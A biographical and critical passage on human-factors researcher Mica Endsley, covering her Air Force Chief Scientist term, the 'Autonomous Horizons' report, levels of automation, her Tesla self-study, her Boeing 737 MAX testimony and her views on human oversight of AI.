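The Kraft award recognizes her work on situation awareness, but it does not establish that her view of the concept was right, since researchers with different views also won it. David Woods, who had called the concept ill-defined in his 1991 article with Sarter, won in 2002, and Peter Hancock, who had proposed a rival definition with Smith, won in 2005.

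In its citation, Purdue credits Endsley with changing how organizations "observe, orient, decide and take action." This is nearly the wording of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat decision-making. Endsley and William Jones had fitted situation awareness into that loop in their 1997 report and described information dominance as completing the loop faster than the enemy.

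Purdue also gave her its Outstanding Industrial Engineer Award in 2013. She and Kaber are members of Texas Tech University's Academy of Industrial Engineers, which honors outstanding graduates of the department and people who have served it with distinction. Endsley is a Certified Professional Ergonomist and a registered professional engineer.

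## Air Force Chief Scientist and public adviser on automation and AI

The US Air Force appointed Endsley its 34th Chief Scientist on June 3, 2013. The Chief Scientist is the independent scientific adviser to the Secretary and the Chief of Staff of the Air Force. According to *Chief Air Force scientist visits TPS* (Amber, 2015), the Chief Scientist looks for technical problems, raises them with the leadership, works on them with commanders and researchers, and represents Air Force science to the public.

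The Chief Scientist cannot order anyone to act on the office's advice. Other organizations run the laboratories and buy the aircraft. The office "does not make decisions regarding official Air Force policy," according to a notice in the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), the main report of Endsley's term.

Endsley became the first female Chief Scientist of the Air Force after many years on its Scientific Advisory Board. She was also an unusual choice because she specialized in human factors, whereas her three immediate predecessors had doctorates in aeronautics or computer science. Leslie reported in *AF appoints first female chief scientist* that Endsley wanted to carry out the recommendations of the office's earlier studies, keep Air Force systems up to date with computing, and use research on human performance to design better equipment.

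In October 2014 Endsley told engineers in Ohio that programs brought in human factors too late and that decision makers often did not see a problem. Rollins (2014), in *AF's chief scientist speaks to human factors society*, reports that she backed a draft "human factors readiness" scale, which she credited to Air Force major Eric Phillips. The military already scored how mature a technology was, but a radar can get a high maturity score before anyone has checked whether a tired operator can read its display. In March 2015 she flew in a research F-16 at the Test Pilot School in California and gave the school feedback on how it taught human factors.

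Both accounts are by Air Force staff writers, and neither reports that the service changed anything as a result. The idea of a readiness scale did last, and HFES published a standard for one in 2021.

### *Autonomous Horizons*

Endsley dated her cover letter for *Autonomous Horizons* June 1, 2015, and the office published the report that summer, after Greg Zacharias had succeeded her. It is the first of three planned volumes and covers human-autonomy teaming, which means designing autonomous systems to work with people who understand them, direct them and can correct them.

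She started with five problems that people had met in decades of working with automation:

- **Brittleness.** Automation works well in the situations its designers foresaw and needs a person for the rest.
- **Lost awareness.** People who monitor a machine fall out of the loop. Their vigilance can drop after as little as 30 minutes.
- **Badly timed workload.** Cockpit automation often saves effort in cruise, when pilots have little to do, and adds it around takeoff and landing.
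- **Poor decision support.** A recommendation is one more thing to consider, so it can slow a decision down, and a wrong one pulls people toward the wrong answer.
- **Misplaced trust.** People rely on a machine too much or too little, and after a failure their trust returns slowly.

Endsley argued that better software would not remove the need for people, because more complex hardware has more ways to fail, more complex software has more bugs, and an enemy will look for situations the designers never considered.

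Her answer was "flexible autonomy," in which control of a task passes back and forth between person and machine. She described six common levels of automation, based on the division of tasks that she and Kaber had used in the 1990s. The right-hand column below gives an invented example in which a hostile radar appears ahead of an aircraft.

| Level | What the system does | Response to the radar |
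|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Nothing | The pilot plans a detour and flies it |
| Implementation aiding | Carries out a person's decisions | The pilot plans a detour and the autopilot flies it |
| Situation awareness support | Combines data into a useful picture | A display shows where the route comes within the radar's range |
| Decision aiding | Suggests and ranks options | The system ranks three detours and the pilot picks one |
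| Supervisory control | Does the whole job, but a person can step in | The system starts a detour and the pilot can overrule it |
| Full autonomy | Does the whole job, and nobody can step in | The system flies the detour regardless of the pilot |

The person should usually choose the level of automation, and can reasonably choose a higher one when the system is trustworthy in that situation, its work is easy to check and a mistake would do little harm. Endsley accepted that the machine could take over by itself when a pilot is unconscious or there is no time to ask. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system, for example, waits until the last instant before a crash, pulls the aircraft up and then gives control back to the pilot.

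Handing tasks back and forth between a person and a machine requires the kind of shared awareness that she had studied between pilots and controllers. For example, a pilot may decide to abandon a landing while the automation continues it. She therefore wanted displays to show the system's goal, its assumptions, its next action and how far to trust its data.

Some of her recommendations went against the enthusiasm for autonomy at the time. She advised designers to "automate only where necessary and at the lowest level necessary," and to try improving the display first. She recommended using decision aids to critique a plan after a person has made it, because someone who has already decided is less likely to be swayed by the machine's suggestion. Seven years before ChatGPT, she also warned that a "glib conversational interface" could make people overestimate a system.

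She wrote that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all, and that existing test methods were generally inadequate for systems that learn. If each aircraft keeps learning after delivery, two of the same type may behave differently, and a pilot's experience with one becomes a poor guide to the other. If engineers freeze the software instead, it may become brittle again. She wanted tests to measure how people and machines perform together, including how the system behaves as it starts to fail.

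The report overstates the evidence for intermediate levels of automation. Endsley wrote that they keep people more aware than full automation does, citing her 1995 experiment with Kiris, but her later experiment with Kaber had suggested the opposite about comprehension.

### Weapons and uncrewed escorts

Shortly before the report came out, Endsley told reporters that there were "no plans" to remove people from the release of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Her statement matched a 2012 Defense Department directive that requires weapon designs to leave room for human judgment over the use of force. Under the directive, an armed drone that loses contact with its operator may not pick new targets. But Endsley's report listed defense against an incoming missile among the cases where a machine might have to act alone.

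She also told the reporters that in five to ten years, uncrewed aircraft could escort crewed ones, carrying extra weapons that the human flight leader would aim with his own jet's sensors. The Air Force later started a program to develop such aircraft, and its first two designs, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, began flying in August and October 2025. Both were still prototypes at the start of 2026, so her forecast was about right for test flights but too early for regular service.

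### Her successor and the dispute over levels

That November, Zacharias (2015) presented Endsley's vision to a House subcommittee in *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* and promised the two remaining volumes. He testified that Air Force researchers had embraced flexible levels of automation as her report described them. His testimony is better evidence of her standing than her own accounts, but it doesn't prove that she changed the research program. The Air Force Research Laboratory had already made flexible autonomy and human-machine teaming a goal in its 2013 strategy, two years before her report.

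Zacharias also said the F-16 collision system had already saved two pilots. Engineers had developed the system long before the report, so it supports Endsley's argument for limited automatic takeover but did not result from that argument.

Some people objected to designing such systems around levels. A Defense Science Board task force had advised the Pentagon in 2012 to stop debating levels of autonomy and use a broader framework, covering who makes which decisions, how this changes during a mission and what trade-offs each design choice involves. One objection is that an engineer learns almost nothing from a single number for a whole aircraft. Another is that a scale running from human to machine implies that one side gains control only when the other loses it, although good teammates often work on the same task together. In 2018 Kaber himself published an article questioning the assumptions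 behind frameworks based on levels.

Endsley replied that year in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*. Her slides for an April talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018), show that by "a key aspect" she meant one of several design decisions. The designer picks a level of automation for each function, such as guidance or targeting, and the level can change during the mission. The designer also decides how many functions the system controls and how detailed a person's instructions must be.

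Assigning a level of automation to each function answers the objection that a single number can't describe a whole system. An F-16 can have full automation for avoiding the ground and very little for choosing a target, and an engineer has to decide on both. It does less to answer doubts about whether the levels predict performance. Knowing that a function is at the "decision aiding" level doesn't tell the engineer how well pilots will recover when the aid fails, and experimental results conflict. The levels are more useful as a list of options than for predicting how people will perform with each one.

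### The automation conundrum

In her 2017 article *From here to autonomy*, Endsley summarized decades of research in what she called the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to notice a problem and take over in time. People trust reliable automation and turn their attention to other things, and those who keep watching still have trouble understanding what they see, as she and Kiris had found.

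The conundrum concerns how well people handle each failure, not how many failures end badly. Suppose a system fails 100 times in 10,000 hours and its operator catches 90 of the failures, leaving ten. A better system fails ten times in the same period, and its less attentive operator catches only half, leaving five, so the combination is safer even though the operator performs worse. In this example, even an operator who caught nothing would only bring the total back to ten. The conundrum is therefore a strong argument against relying on people to catch failures, but it doesn't show that designers should limit automation.

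In her 2018 slides, Endsley applied the argument to cars. Waymo's test vehicles drove 5,596 miles per disengagement in 2017, counting each time the automation stopped driving or the test driver took over. Human drivers averaged about 490,000 miles per crash. She concluded that until the cars did better than people, they would need alert drivers. The comparison makes the cars look worse than they were, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Waymo has since carried passengers with nobody at the wheel, which removes the driver's job of monitoring the automation.

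### Six months in a Tesla

Endsley studied the monitoring problem by driving her own Tesla Model S for six months and recording her experiences with its automated features, including her situation awareness and any problems. She published the results in 2017.

*Acclimatizing to automation*, by Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, summarizes the findings. Endsley reported better situation awareness with the automation on, because she could spend less effort controlling the car and more watching traffic and signs. But at times her attention lapsed, she misunderstood which mode the car was in, or the mode changed unexpectedly. Her trust in the system rose over the six months. Her workload was low, averaging about 1.3 out of 5 in the first two months and 1.0 in the next two.

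Endsley concluded that automation had made her awareness more variable rather than simply better or worse. This usefully refines the out-of-the-loop problem, because a driver who is more aware than usual for an hour can still be looking away at the moment they need to react.

The study's only participant was Endsley, who was also the author of the theory. It can show that these problems occur in real traffic, but not how often other drivers have them. The reported gain in awareness is the weakest finding because Endsley was judging herself. Her own 2020 meta-analysis found that such judgments match objective measures poorly. Later research on other drivers gives some support. Heikoop and colleagues had nine test drivers use Tesla's Autopilot on British motorways and found that their workload was low and fell further over time. In a 2023 study by Nordhoff and colleagues, 46% of Tesla drivers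 believed that Autopilot improved their awareness and 45% reported more complacency.

### Testimony on the Boeing 737 MAX

On December 11, 2019, Endsley testified to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure about the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. She represented HFES as chair of its Government Relations Committee, according to Kim (2019) in *Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) Testifies at U.S. House of Representatives*.

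Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it acted repeatedly on a false reading. In her written statement, *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* (Endsley, 2019), Endsley pointed out that Boeing had built a version for an Air Force tanker that compared two sensors and acted only once.

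The pilots in Indonesia had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training, and no display showed that it was active. They got warnings about airspeed and altitude, which sent them to the wrong checklists. Boeing had assumed that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds. Endsley cited a NASA study in which pilots responded correctly to 86% of the emergencies they had trained for and 7% of those they had not.

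The Ethiopian crew had an emergency directive issued after the first crash, and they switched off the electric trim, the motor MCAS used to move the tail. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could hardly adjust the tail by hand. They pulled on the controls for about two and a half minutes until, presumably, they could no longer hold the nose up. They then switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

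Endsley listed seven design principles that she thought could have prevented the accidents. MCAS should have compared both sensors and shut itself off when they disagreed, and pulling back on the control column should have stopped it. Pilots needed a display of what MCAS was doing, simulator practice with its failures, and one clear warning instead of several misleading ones. The other principles were to limit distractions and help crews find the common cause of several alarms. She also criticized the Federal Aviation Administration for letting Boeing do much of its own certification testing and for having too few human factors engineers.

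Her account of the design is persuasive because it rests on what the aircraft did and what the crews could see. Her claim that the Ethiopian pilots had probably lost awareness of their airspeed by relying too much on the automatic throttle is less well supported. Investigators had published only a preliminary report, and she was inferring what the pilots knew from how the flight went. Flach and Dekker had warned against this use of her concept. She also said she did not know whether Boeing had put human factors engineers on the MCAS design, though she thought it highly unlikely that their concerns had received enough attention.

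### The National Academies and Charles River Analytics

Endsley had served on panels of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, since the 1990s. She worked on displays for soldiers from 1994 to 1996 and sat on the Aeronautics and Space Engineering Board from 2008 to 2013. She later chaired an 11-member committee on research topics for the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people perform in military systems. Its members included Nancy Cooke, an expert on teams, and John Lee, an expert on trust in automation.

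The result was the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of existing research and a list of what to study next. The committee concluded that AI would not take over most jobs completely, so designers should build it to support human decisions. Its definition of bias was much broader than unfair treatment of a group of people, and included any use of an AI system in conditions outside its training. It also wanted researchers to test people and AI together, looking for cases where human habits, the surroundings and the AI's blind spots combine to cause a failure. The committee used Endsley's definition of situation awareness, so its agreement with her on that subject is not independent support for her theory.

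Endsley joined the board of Charles River Analytics, which develops intelligent systems, in 2020. Zacharias co-founded the company long before he succeeded her at the Air Force. She therefore has a business interest in the field she advises on, through both Charles River and SA Technologies, which sells the kind of expertise she tells employers to hire.

### Her position on AI

Endsley set out her views on modern AI most fully in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023). The title refers to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automation makes the human's job harder and more important. Endsley thought this also applied to AI and added five ironies.

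Her first point was that AI was still not very intelligent. She called ChatGPT an excellent mimic that rephrased stored information and could not deal with truly new problems. This view was common in early 2023, but it no longer describes the leading models, which can solve problems whose answers were not in their training data.

The other four matter more now, because each gets worse as AI improves:

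- An AI system that keeps learning is hard to understand, and what a user learned about it last year may be out of date.
- People normally make up for an unreliable machine by watching it more closely when it is likely to struggle. A capable one gives them little reason to, and they are bad at noticing that their own awareness has dropped.
- The system's biases are hard to see and affect the person who is supposed to catch them.
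- Fluent language hides the clues, such as sources and signs of doubt, that help people decide what to believe.

An invented example shows why the effect on the reviewer matters. An AI system gets ten of every hundred cases wrong. A reviewer who judged each case independently would catch eight of those errors and miss two. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first tends to look for reasons to agree with it, and might catch only four and miss six. An organization that assumed independent review would underestimate the number of missed errors by a factor of three.

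Endsley's evidence for the irony about language is weaker. She cited a test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 known misinformation topics. The test shows that the model would write falsehoods, but not that readers believed them more because they were well written.

Endsley wanted developers to label AI output, tell users about known limits and leave people enough control to intervene in time. Explanations can help people learn how a system works, but a pilot has no time to read one in an emergency, so the display has to show the system's state, confidence and next action in real time. Because models change, she wanted developers to test each new version with users before release. She also discouraged the words "intelligent" and "autonomous" because she thought they overstated what the systems could do, although she had published a report called *Autonomous Horizons*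 eight years earlier.

In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley called herself "a cautious optimist." She said a bad film recommendation does little harm, but for safety-critical work "we're a long way from being able to trust AI." She advised managers to hire people who understand how workers use technology and to test workers and technology together.

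Her advice assumes that a person can improve on the AI's decision. Where the AI is clearly better at a task, a reviewer who overrules it may add more errors than they remove, and better displays would only partly fix that. Oversight also becomes harder when one person has to follow several systems. Schmidt (2024) reports in *Dr. Mica Endsley* that after her talk to an Air Force audience in March 2023, a listener asked what happens with more than one AI. In September 2026 she was one of three speakers at the National Academies' webinar *Trust and Transparency in Human-AI Teams*, which covered human oversight and when AI should defer to people.
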